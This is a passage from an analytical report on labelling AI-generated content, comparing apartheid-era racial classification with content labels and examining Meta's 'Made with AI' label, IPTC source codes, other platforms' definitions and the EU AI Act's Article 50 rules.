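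In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a larger change, dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). The proposal calls for a "colorblind" count and describes race as an "immaterial" personal characteristic. That is also a value judgment, since it concerns which facts about people are worth recording. The bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to reply.

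The government would still collect some racial data through other surveys, and it could take people's race from existing records. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then have more power to decide a person's race. Contreras notes that the proposal leaves open whether records would replace people's own answers. The comment period closed on 2 November, after more than 100,000 submissions. An outside analysis of 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample.

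### Using racial categories to find discrimination

Apartheid officials used racial categories to deny people rights, but the same kinds of category can help show when people are being denied rights. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, has required large employers to report how many workers of each race and sex they have in ten broad job categories. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC has used these figures to set priorities and inform some investigations.

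Suppose a company reports that Black employees hold 40% of its labouring jobs and 2% of its management jobs. The difference gives an investigator a reason to look at how the company promotes people, though it does not prove discrimination, because the applicants may have had different experience. Nobody could calculate either percentage without racial categories.

In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports. According to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, the majority argued that the reports burden employers and that the commission's power to investigate is more reliable. They also feared that employers would try to correct an imbalance by discriminating in the other direction. Employers may treat a statistic as a quota. But an investigation often starts with a complaint, and a worker who misses a promotion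 can rarely see who was promoted across the whole company.

Voting rights cases need similar data. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census figures to investigate complaints and win cases for Latino voters. South Africa repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991, but its government still uses the old racial groups to track whether people disadvantaged by apartheid are catching up.

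### What carries over to content labels

Mixed cases are a problem for content labels too. A scheme with only two classes, human and AI, has to put the nurse's translated article in one of them. A third class, such as "AI-assisted", has the same weakness as a "multiracial" box, because it would group her article with a novel whose author used a chatbot to fix the commas. Following the 1997 approach, a label could record several facts about one work, for instance that a person made the argument and a model wrote the English. Anyone filtering or counting such works would still need a rule for combining those facts, and the right rule would depend on the purpose.

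Labels for AI-generated content also face the conflict between descent and appearance. A C2PA manifest records a file's descent, while a detector classifies the file by its appearance. If a photograph has a valid record from a camera but a detector flags it as AI-generated, the platform needs to have decided in advance which evidence prevails. Otherwise the label may depend on which official or piece of software checks the picture first.

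Whoever has to prove the origin of a work is likely to lose when proof is scarce. Abraham Laing's blood tests were consistent with his account but could not prove it. Similarly, a writer's drafts often make human authorship more likely without ruling out the use of a model. A fair scheme would therefore also require some evidence from the accuser. Even the 1950 Act required a sworn statement from anyone who challenged another person's race.

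Appeals can correct only some kinds of mistake. South Africans formally had notice, a hearing, a board and access to the courts, but the boards had to apply the Act's definitions and could not rule that the state should not assign races. Similarly, an appeal against a content label can establish that a photographer used no generative tool, but it cannot help a photographer who used one and thinks the use was too trivial to label.

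The comparison has firm limits because apartheid classified people, while a content label classifies a work. The laws that relied on the register took away people's rights. A wrong label can lose the work's maker money or damage their reputation, which may be serious, but it does not take away their home, vote or marriage. The maker can also publish something else, whereas Laing's classification applied to her wherever she went. Torque describes an effect on people's lives, so the word fits a mislabelled picture only loosely.

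There is also usually a fact about how a work was made, even if nobody can recover it. Either a camera recorded the flood or a model generated the image. Laing's parentage was also a fact, but there was no further fact about her race for the judge to discover, so he could only apply whichever definition Parliament had chosen.

Most of apartheid's harm came from how the state treated each racial group, rather than from misclassification. Laing became famous because the state reclassified her even though her parents were white, but it classified millions of Black South Africans without dispute and denied them the vote and the freedom to live where they chose. A perfectly accurate register would not have helped them. Content labels, by contrast, do much of their damage through mistakes, so better evidence can reduce it.

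## Meta's "Made with AI" label on photographs

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began putting the words "Made with AI" on posts whose files recorded the use of a generative tool. Within weeks, photographers found the label on pictures they had taken with ordinary cameras. Meta changed the wording in July, and in September it moved the notice for edited photographs into a menu. It relied on the same kind of evidence throughout, so the revisions mainly changed which labeling errors it accepted.

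### The Oversight Board's advice

The label originated with a video made without AI. In October 2022, President Biden put an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that repeated the moment of contact, so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media then banned only videos altered with AI to show people saying words they had not said. The clip met neither condition, so Meta left it up.

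The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed with that outcome but called the rule incoherent. Its main objection in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) was that the rule depended on how someone had made a video rather than on the harm the video could do. Experts had told the board that edits made without AI were common and not necessarily less misleading. The board advised Meta to disregard how media was made and to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, instead labeling it as significantly altered and warning that it could mislead.

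The Oversight Board was asking for an impact label, a warning that applies whatever tools the maker used. Meta instead announced a process label, "Made with AI", which would have been untrue of the Biden clip. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the board still welcomed the plan because it would give people more context in an important year for elections.

### From the editing program to the label

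Meta applied the label when people declared their use of AI or when its systems found a signal in the file. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes an explanation from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram: "It's just the metadata on the image." He said that people were doing harmless things in Photoshop that technically used AI, and that Instagram was following the mark in the file.

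When a photographer edits a picture with one of Adobe's generative tools and saves it, the program may write a C2PA manifest that names the tool and includes a code for the source of the image. The codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Software can put a code in the manifest or, as IPTC recommends for generated images, in ordinary metadata called XMP. After the upload, Meta's system adds the label if it finds these signals, without examining the picture itself.

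IPTC's *Digital Source Type* gives the current definitions. These codes matter most for photographs:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A digital camera or recorder captured the scene from life |
| computationalCapture | A device merged several frames automatically without generative AI, as many phones do |
| negativeFilm | Somebody digitised the picture from a film negative |
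| humanEdits | People corrected or enhanced the picture with non-generative tools |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm changed the picture but not its main content, for example by sharpening it |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Somebody edited the picture with a generative model, for example to fill in or extend part of it |
| compositeSynthetic | The picture combines several elements, and generative AI made at least one |
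| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model created the picture |

The code for generative edits has existed since July 2023, so when Meta launched the label, it could have distinguished edited photographs from generated ones wherever programs used the codes as intended. Instead, it labeled both "Made with AI".

In September 2024 IPTC retired two codes that required value judgments. It dropped "Original media with minor human edits" because deciding what is minor is subjective, and "Digital art" to avoid having to say what art is. The first code's replacement, humanEdits, covers any edit made with non-generative tools, however drastic. This makes the code easier to apply, but it makes the kind of tool matter more than the size of the change. Using algorithmicallyEnhanced also still requires a judgment about size, since somebody has to decide what a picture's "main content" is.

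IPTC says its codes describe only how a work was made, not anyone's intent, which is why it has no code for "deepfake". A newspaper photo editor can look up the code and ask the photographer about it, but an Instagram user saw only "Made with AI", and only in the mobile app.

### One speck, two tools

The photography news site PetaPixel tested which Photoshop edits led Instagram to label a photograph (*Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*, 2024). It used four tools to remove the same tiny mark from a wall in a photograph of a street below the Galata Tower in Istanbul. Instagram labelled the photograph when PetaPixel used Generative Fill, which has a model produce new pixels for the selected area. It added no label when PetaPixel used the Clone Stamp, which copies pixels from elsewhere in the picture, or two other conventional tools, the Spot Healing Brush and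 Content-Aware Fill.

The results looked the same, but Generative Fill adds a signed C2PA record to the file, and the older tools do not. The record names Firefly, Adobe's generative model, and gives a code for the image's source. IPTC's definition of a generative edit fits the case exactly, because it includes inpainting, or filling in part of a picture. The label therefore had some basis as a description of how the photograph was edited, but it was useless for judging whether the photograph showed the street truthfully, since both versions were accurate except for one missing speck.

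PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports further tests, in which the label corresponded only loosely to the size of an edit. Replacing a dog with a kitten in Generative Fill produced the same label as removing a speck. Photoshop's Sky Replacement also uses AI but didn't trigger the label. Neither did Generative Remove in Lightroom, another Adobe program, even when the tester used it to remove a lamp-post. Generative Remove also runs on Firefly, but Adobe was still testing it and had not yet attached C2PA records to its results.

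Images generated entirely by AI could also go unlabeled. Pictures from an online version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, carried no label on Instagram. Meta did label pictures from its own generator, but a screenshot of one went unlabeled even though Meta's watermark was still visible on it. Photographers could remove the label from an edited picture by pasting the picture into a new Photoshop document and saving it again.

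### Known and suspected causes

Some of the photographers who complained about the label had used generative tools to remove something from their photographs. Peter Yan asked Mosseri why Instagram had labelled his photograph of Mount Fuji, and said he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop, but he had used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin. Matt Suess set out at 3:30 in the morning to photograph sunrise in a Utah national park, and then removed a dust spot with Generative Fill. He told the columnist Dave Lee (2024) that the label would make an ordinary viewer think "the whole thing was a prompt".

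The two best-known cases are less clear. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, posted a scan of an old 35mm photograph of a basketball game and could not remove the label, even after unticking it. In TechCrunch's *Meta is tagging real photos as ‘Made with AI,’ say photographers* (2024), Souza said he suspected that the label was triggered by a change to Adobe's cropping tool, which now made him "flatten" a picture before saving it as a JPEG. Meta would not discuss his case on the record, and nobody appears to have reproduced the fault.

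The other picture showed the Kolkata Knight Riders, a cricket team, celebrating their victory in the Indian Premier League. The celebration was real. TechCrunch called the label incorrect but did not establish how anyone had edited the photograph or what had triggered the label. If an editor had used Generative Fill to remove a stray cable, for example, Meta was applying the same rule it had applied to Yan. If nobody had used generative AI, the label was a false positive by any definition. The same uncertainty applies to Souza's scan.

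### "AI info" and the move to the menu

Users who tapped "Made with AI" saw a more careful statement, that generative AI "may have been used to create or edit" the content. On 1 July Meta changed the label to "AI info". *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Partnership on AI's summary of Meta's own case study, explains that labels on minor edits had surprised many creators and that the new wording was meant to cover content either made or edited with AI. The new label was harder to call false but also less informative. Meta still applied it to the same images, so viewers could not tell whether AI had removed a speck or invented the scene without opening the label.

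PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* quotes Meta's announcement of the September change, which would keep the visible label on content "generated by an AI tool" and move it to the post's menu for content that AI had only modified. Meta said this would better reflect the extent of AI use, but it does so only roughly, because a small edit and a large one can carry the same code. The photograph with the missing speck and the one with the substituted kitten both count as edited. The Verge (2024) warned that removing labels from manipulated photographs could make it harder for people to avoid being misled, especially as the editing tools on new phones improved.

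Figures from the following month suggest that few people would find a notice in a menu. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that from 1 to 29 October 2024, "AI info" labels appeared on screen more than a trillion times on Instagram, on over 330 million pieces of content, and more than 380 billion times on Facebook, on over 360 million pieces. People clicked or otherwise interacted with the labels over 60 million times on Instagram and 26 million times on Facebook, or roughly once every 15,000 views. On Threads, which had far fewer labels, the rate was about one in 300.

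Meta's figures count a view whenever a label loaded, whether or not anyone noticed it, and include only content whose label had some recorded activity. Meta cautioned that the count might miss labels on some edited content. The totals don't measure how many labels were correct. A viewer may learn enough from a visible label without clicking it, but only people who open a menu see a notice placed there.

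### The election-year defence

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had written that the company would keep its approach through a year of important elections around the world. Lee took this to mean that Meta considered upsetting photographers much less harmful than letting fake images influence a vote. That view has some merit, because a platform can later correct a wrong label but not an election result. Some photographers also sided with Meta because they thought people should disclose any use of AI.

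The defence is weak because the additional labels fell mostly on honest users. Labelling every file that carries a generative-edit code catches only people who used a tool that writes the code and then left it in place. Someone preparing a fake for an election could remove the code by taking a screenshot, so Meta was accepting more complaints from honest users for little protection against determined liars.

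The May rule did give the public some protection against careless deceivers. Suppose a man uses Generative Fill to put a gun in a protester's hand and posts the picture straight from Photoshop. The May rule would have put a visible label on the picture, while the September rule would put the notice in the menu. This is the strongest reason to regret the change, and it holds despite photographers' complaints about specks.

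The photographers' complaints were still reasonable, because their reputations depend partly on having been at the scene, and the label suggested they had not been. PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024) adds that many photographers associate generative AI with companies training models on their work without permission. None of these reports estimates lost income or commissions, so the harm to photographers is hard to compare with the risk of a fake image deceiving people.

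PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) repeats a photographer's argument that nobody cares which tool removed an object when the end result is the same. The argument is persuasive when the object is a speck, but applied consistently, it would also require a label on a photo into which someone had pasted a gun by hand, which brings back the Oversight Board's original proposal. Such a rule requires someone to judge whether an edit changes what the picture shows, which can't be determined from a code that records the image's source.

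Adobe told PetaPixel that platforms should label an image as made with AI only if it was entirely AI-generated, and should let people view the full editing record of anything else. Adobe sells editing tools and had an interest in keeping the label off its customers' pictures, but it had a sensible reason, which was that millions of people now use AI for touch-ups they used to make without it. Meta's September rule came close to Adobe's position, and it too would disclose a gun added to a photo with AI only in the menu.

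Meta has a stronger "High-Risk" label for serious cases but has not always used it. In a later decision, *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board found that Meta should have applied the label to an altered, photorealistic video that was likely to deceive the public during a significant event.

### Meta's rules in 2026

For ordinary posts, Meta still uses the division it introduced in September 2024. According to its help page *How to identify AI content on Meta products*, a post gets a visible "AI info" label if a signal shows that AI created the content, and a notice in the post's menu if a signal shows that AI modified it. Meta acknowledges on the page that software may add such a signal even when AI only changes a picture's size or colour.

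Users must also declare some content themselves. For most of 2026, this rule covered photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered, with or without AI, but not still images. For example, users had to label a short video with a lifelike AI voiceover, but not a generated picture of a person riding a bull.

On 2 December Meta extended the labeling requirement to realistic AI-generated images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta will limit the reach of undisclosed content and notify the creator, who can then add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new people. Obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits are exempt. *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026)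 describes the same penalty on Facebook and Instagram.

The new rule is closer to the board's 2024 advice because it depends on whether a picture could pass for real. It also relies on the words "realistic" and "minimal", and "minimal" is the kind of word that IPTC abandoned as subjective. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026), a news summary, gives cropping, trimming and brightness as examples of minor edits. Removing a speck would presumably also qualify, but removing a rubbish bin from in front of Mount Fuji is more debatable. The summary also describes a "Captured with a camera" label for verified photographs, which is close to what PetaPixel suggested in 2024.

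Creators can lose an audience through mistakes under this rule, and Meta's detection still seems unreliable. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) and Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported that Instagram was labelling real photographs and missing generated ones. Some users blamed the background remover in Canva, a design program. gen-ai.news guessed that Meta's system was reading metadata or traces of processing, but Meta had not confirmed a cause. The publication Indicator found similar gaps beyond Instagram when it posted more than 200 generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. Even the best two, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labelled them inconsistently.

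Meta now labels some accounts as well as posts. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, Instagram introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label in May 2026 and said using it would not affect distribution. Instagram later told accounts that feature an AI-generated person to add an "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations, which would reduce their income. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves do not need the profile label.

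Advertisements have separate rules, and two versions of Meta's help page from 2026 differ. The British version covers images that advertisers created or materially edited with Meta's own generative tools, but not those made with other companies' tools. The label appears in the advertisement's menu, or beside the word "Sponsored" if the image contains a photorealistic AI-generated person. The newer American version includes other companies' tools and says only that the label will sometimes appear beside "Sponsored". Neither version requires a label for resizing or colour correction. Regardless of these label rules, advertisers on social issues, elections or politics must disclose AI-created or AI-edited images, video and audio.

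The British rule treats a fake person as more important than a fake product or background. This is easy to defend, since a customer may trust a smiling face cream user who does not exist. But a generated picture of the cream's effects on skin could mislead the same customer just as badly.

### How other platforms define AI content

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined forty platforms in 2025 and found only nine that explicitly defined AI-generated content or related terms. The nine platforms' definitions would classify the same photographs differently.

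TikTok's help page defines AI-generated content to include anything "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes". Read literally, this covers the Istanbul photograph with its missing speck, and even a picture cleaned up with AI noise reduction. But TikTok's label for creators covers edits only if they are significant, so a photographer could post a picture that meets the definition but not the description on the label.

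Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, calls a work AI-generated only if AI carried out "all or most of the production process". Under that definition, neither the speck nor the kitten would count, and the protester's gun probably would not either, since a person took the rest of the photograph. The definition suits a site whose users mainly want to know who drew a picture, but it would work badly for a news feed, where a small alteration can change the whole meaning of a photograph.

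Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, defines deepfakes as digitally altered media that show people or events "in a way that is not real or did not occur". The image with the gun would qualify whether the man had used Generative Fill or pasted the gun in by hand. On a natural reading, the looped clip of Biden would qualify too.

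## The European Union's line between editing and generating

Pixiv and Patreon can each define AI content to suit their own users, but the European Union needs definitions that work for a newspaper, a car maker and an app that removes red-eye. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the rules on labels, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act leaves the boundary between editing and generating vague. Six independent experts added some detail in a voluntary code of practice, completed in June 2026 after two drafts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added more in guidelines published in July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

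### Two duties in Article 50

Article 50 gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. If an advertising agency makes a poster with an image generator, the company that made the generator is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate, and must give people a way to detect it. The duty applies whether or not the content could mislead anyone, so even a cartoon dragon needs a mark. It also covers human work that AI has partly altered.

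In the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) commit the companies that sign it to using both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, reasoning that no single technique yet meets all the Act's technical requirements. For plain text they accept a watermark alone, but concede that it may be less reliable in shorter passages. In March 2026 the newsletter aicentral, in *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, cited an audit of 50 generative systems that found invisible watermarks in only eight.

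Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake, or when they use AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. People must be able to see or hear the notice by the time they first encounter the content. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because nobody can see it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a notice under layers of menu options is not clear enough. Meta now uses a menu for its notice on edited photographs.

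The visible label is partly a process label and partly an impact label. Bontcheva and colleagues write that it should tell people that the content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. But a deployer is required to use the label only when a picture or recording could pass for authentic, or when nobody has taken editorial responsibility for a text. Both conditions are reasons for caution, so someone who understood the rule could sensibly treat the label as a warning.

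Private individuals have no duty to label. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. A company that made the same video would have to label it. The exemption means that millions of people are not legally required to label jokes and family pictures, but a private person's fake video of a minister can reach as many voters as a company's. The provider's mark should still be in the file unless it has been lost.

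Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers either. But the Digital Services Act covers the largest of them. Among the measures it lists for reducing systemic risks is prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whatever tools the maker used. The looped clip of President Biden, which involved no AI, is therefore outside Article 50 but could be labeled under the Digital Services Act.

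### From "AI-assisted" to "modified"

The first draft of the code, in December 2025, had two classes. According to the law firm Freshfields, "fully AI-generated" meant content that a system produced autonomously, without any authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" meant a mixture of human and AI work, and the examples included beauty filters and removing objects from photographs. *EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, also lists replaced faces and voices, and "seemingly small AI-alterations" such as a colour adjustment that changes somebody's skin tone. The law firm Ashurst says the drafters wanted a shared vocabulary so that platforms and services would identify the same content consistently.

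The second class was very broad. It included both skin smoothing and face swaps, though "assisted" is an odd word for a face swap. It would also have included the nurse's translated article, if the article needed a label at all.

In March 2026 the drafters dropped both classes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced that the taxonomy had been "completely removed" as part of a more flexible and practice-oriented approach. The Commission also wanted the new draft to reduce the burden of compliance. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made measures beyond the Act's requirements voluntary and left the scope of definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. They do not link either decision to the taxonomy,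 but the first fits its removal well, because Article 50 requires a deployer to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated" but not to specify which.

aicentral offered a less charitable explanation, that the Commission had tried to define the most important boundary in the whole scheme and failed. The newsletter compared a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who invents a picture of a politician. Both use generative AI, and the second draft left the companies under regulation to decide which of them needed a label.

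The criticism was fair in March, but the July guidelines have since supplied criteria. How much the deletion mattered also depends on the taxonomy's purpose, which the law firms interpret differently. Freshfields read it as sorting content that already qualified as a deepfake or as public-interest text. In that case, deleting it changed how detailed a label would be, but not which content needed one. Cooley read it as a way to decide what counted as a deepfake, which would make its deletion more serious.

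The second draft kept the distinction as a suggestion, offering "Generated with AI" and "Manipulated with AI" as possible wording. In June the distinction returned in the EU's three official icons, which deployers can use free of charge. The basic icon consists of the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "generated" or "modified". Bontcheva and colleagues justify the extra words with user tests in several member states. People noticed all the designs, but those with explicit text did significantly better on noticeability and clarity.

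Signatories must show the letters "AI", but specifying "generated" or "modified" is optional, and they may design an equivalent label of their own. "Modified" is a better word than its predecessors because it does not suggest harmless help, as "assisted" does, or deceit, as the Act's own term "manipulated" does.

The tests support using words on the icons, but they do not show when to use one word rather than the other. Sekwenz, whose paper analyses the March draft, describes the "generated" icon as meant for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control beyond the prompt. The "modified" icon is for existing content that somebody has partly altered with AI. If an illustrator generates a street scene and then repaints half of it by hand, the picture contains too much human work for the first icon, and it did not begin as existing work, as the second requires. She could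 use the basic icon, which would then cover content that fits neither of the other two.

### The test for standard editing

The Act exempts providers from marking a system's output when the system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or when it does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses the same three criteria to decide whether an alteration is substantial.

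Its examples show where it would draw the line:

| What the AI works on | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting spelling and grammar, minor polishing, translating | Summarising, or rewriting so that the style, structure and meaning change |
| Colour | Minor corrections, turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one | Changing a person's skin colour, or changing colours so much that the message changes |
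| Objects and backgrounds | Removing dust spots, obscuring a background, filling in pixels to fit a new format | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Faces and bodies | Removing red-eye, blurring a face | Replacing a face, changing it substantially, altering the shape of a body |
| Voices | Giving a disabled person a customised synthetic voice to communicate with | Producing realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
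| Video | Limited stabilisation, minor changes of speed | Showing realistic events that did not happen |

By these examples, the speck that earned a street photograph Meta's "Made with AI" label would not even need a hidden mark.

Several pairs of examples involve much the same technology. A customised voice for somebody who can no longer speak may imitate that person's old voice, and voice-cloning fraud also imitates a real person's voice. The Commission exempts assistive tools on the grounds that they only transform authentic human input and do not change its meaning. This is a judgment about whose words they are and why the person needs the tool. It is also humane, because a mark would classify everything the person said aloud as artificial.

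Colourising is harder to reconcile with the rest of the list. A black-and-white portrait does not record colours, so the software has to guess them, including the sitter's complexion. If it makes a dark-skinned woman look pale, that is very close to changing her skin colour, which requires a mark. Yet the Commission lists the conversion of black-and-white pictures as exempt, without conditions. The portrait could still require a mark under the general test, but only if somebody knew what the woman had looked like.

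Translations and summaries both put an author's argument into different words. The best reason for treating them differently is that a translator is supposed to leave nothing out, while a summariser has to choose what to omit. A summary is therefore more likely to change the meaning, though a good summary can be more faithful than a bad translation. Style is also part of the test, and a translation nearly always changes it somewhat.

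The larger difficulty is that the provider's software has to apply the test. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, but the software adds the mark when it produces the file, before anyone knows how people will use it. Suppose a phone app removes a man from the edge of a photograph. The app performs the same operation whether he was a stranger on a beach, where removing him changes nothing important, or was at a meeting he now denies attending, where removing him destroys the evidence.

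A cautious provider will probably mark everything such a tool produces, because a missing mark could lead to a fine and an unnecessary one is harder to punish. The Act does, however, also require marking systems to be reliable. Extra marks do little harm while they stay invisible, but the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and notes that the largest platforms may use them to label content. The beach photograph could then carry an AI label because of a mark that the test did not require.

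### When an advertisement is a deepfake

In *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, Constantin (2026) described the new rules as covering content that "looks authentic but is not". This description fits the deployer's duty better than the provider's. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

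The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic depiction of an AI-invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but one of an elephant driving a car cannot. Fisher favored a similar line in principle but doubted that platforms could apply it. The EU instead leaves the decision to whoever made the content, who at least knows what is real in it.

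Content can count as a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission also says deployers must consider the people likely to see the content, including children and older people with less experience of AI, rather than the average viewer usually used in law. A clip could therefore count as a deepfake on a children's channel but not at an animation festival.

Whether an advertisement is a deepfake depends largely on what the AI changed. A generated picture that makes a product look better than it really is, and so could mislead customers, is a deepfake. So is a video in which AI makes a celebrity appear to promote something. A picture of a real car against a generated background is not a deepfake if it is unlikely to mislead people about the car. A film of mice arguing about cheese is not one either, since nobody will mistake it for a real recording.

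The same edit can therefore require a label for one product but not for another. If a car maker places a real car on an invented coast road, the picture needs no label because the road only sets the mood. A hotel picture with the same coast added outside the bedroom windows is probably a deepfake, because guests pay for the view. The EU rule would also cover both face cream advertisements that Meta's British rule for advertisers treated differently, one with an invented customer and one with an invented effect on skin.

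Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that does not spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could carry the notice in its opening credits. Advertisers can rarely rely on this lighter rule because the Commission excludes purely commercial content, such as a teleshopping video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product. If a deepfake is both creative and informative, the stricter rule applies.

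A photographer who makes a hamburger look bigger by photographing it up close and retouching the image by hand does not need an AI label, even if the result is misleading. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading advertising, whether or not it uses AI, and labelling an unlawful advertisement does not make it lawful. The label probably adds most when an advertisement complies with consumer law, for example when it shows a realistic model who does not exist but makes no false claim about the product.

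### Reviewed text and the editorial exemption

The duty to label text covers writing about politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and any other development that may be a subject of public debate. It includes a lifestyle website's article on diets for a particular disease, but not a fantasy novel. As in the nurse's case, a publisher does not have to label the text if it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

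The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by somebody who knows the subject, including at least fact-checking. A spelling check does not qualify, nor does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text or a review by a second AI system. The exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

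A newspaper can therefore print an AI-rewritten article without a label if the editor-in-chief has exercised editorial control over it and the publisher takes responsibility. The Commission contrasts this with a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed, which needs a label. These outcomes don't depend on accuracy, so they would be the same if every sentence in the book were true and the editor had missed an error in the article.

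The argument for this difference is accountability. If the newspaper is wrong, readers know whom to complain to, and the Commission wants contact details for the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find. An editor who may have to answer for an article has a reason to check it. Unlike Fisher's exemption for adopted text, the EU's requires a fact-check.

The argument against the exemption is that readers want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Europeans "have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" is the work of AI, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. She added that this mattered especially for content that can shape public debate, which is what newspapers publish. Under the exemption, a newspaper could fill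 its opinion pages with carefully checked AI text without telling readers. Subscribers who pay to read a particular columnist's thoughts would not be getting them, even if the text were accurate.

The exemption is also easier for established institutions to use. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy, name the person responsible and describe the staff and measures they devote to review. The policy can be proportionate to their size, but a small charity with a website still has more work to do than a newspaper with long-standing editorial procedures.

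Signatories do not have to document the review of each text. This reduces paperwork and protects newsrooms from intrusive inspections, but it makes the exemption hard to check. An official investigating a suspicious article may find a good policy but no evidence that anyone read the article. The official will then probably give more weight to a well-known publisher's word than to a blogger's.

The reviewer does not have to be independent either. The Commission's examples of exempt text include a listed company's sustainability report, reviewed by the company's own professionals in functions such as compliance. These reviewers may know the subject very well, but they work for the company whose record the report describes.

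Individuals can still qualify under the rule. The Act allows a natural person to hold editorial responsibility, and the Commission does not require a reviewer other than the author. A climate scientist who checked every claim in her own AI-drafted book and published her contact details would seem to qualify. The book in the Commission's example fails because no competent person reviewed it, and it would fail for the same reason if a large publisher had issued it. Institutions do have an advantage, mostly in cost and credibility.

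The exemption is a reasonable way to handle unreliable text, but it does little for readers who care about authorship for its own sake. It also covers only text, so a newspaper must label a deepfake even if its editors have approved it. This makes sense if people judge an article partly by who takes responsibility for it but treat a photograph or recording as evidence in itself.

### Translation under both duties

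An AI translation needs no mark, but the publisher's separate duty to label can still apply to it. The Commission's examples support this reading, because they list a human-reviewed translation of a human-written article among the texts that qualify for the editorial exemption. A text needs that exemption only if the labelling duty would otherwise apply.

The structure of Article 50 may explain this. The paragraph on marking has an exception for standard editing and minor alterations, but the paragraph on labelling does not. The labelling paragraph covers text that AI "generates or manipulates", with exemptions only for law enforcement and for reviewed text. Read strictly, it could apply to an article in which AI had corrected the spelling, which the Commission is very unlikely to intend. It would have been clearer to state whether a minor alteration counts as manipulation under both paragraphs.

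The resulting text may need a label but carries no mark. An authority that suspected a website of publishing unreviewed translations could not check for a watermark and would have to rely on complaints or the publisher's account. If the nurse in Porto translated her article herself and posted it purely as a private citizen, she would not be a deployer and would have no duty to label it.

### What platforms report doing with synthetic media

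Platforms were acting on AI content before Article 50 applied. Of the 153 million platform statements about synthetic media that Sekwenz examined, about 130 million were for removals and 1.42 million were for labels.

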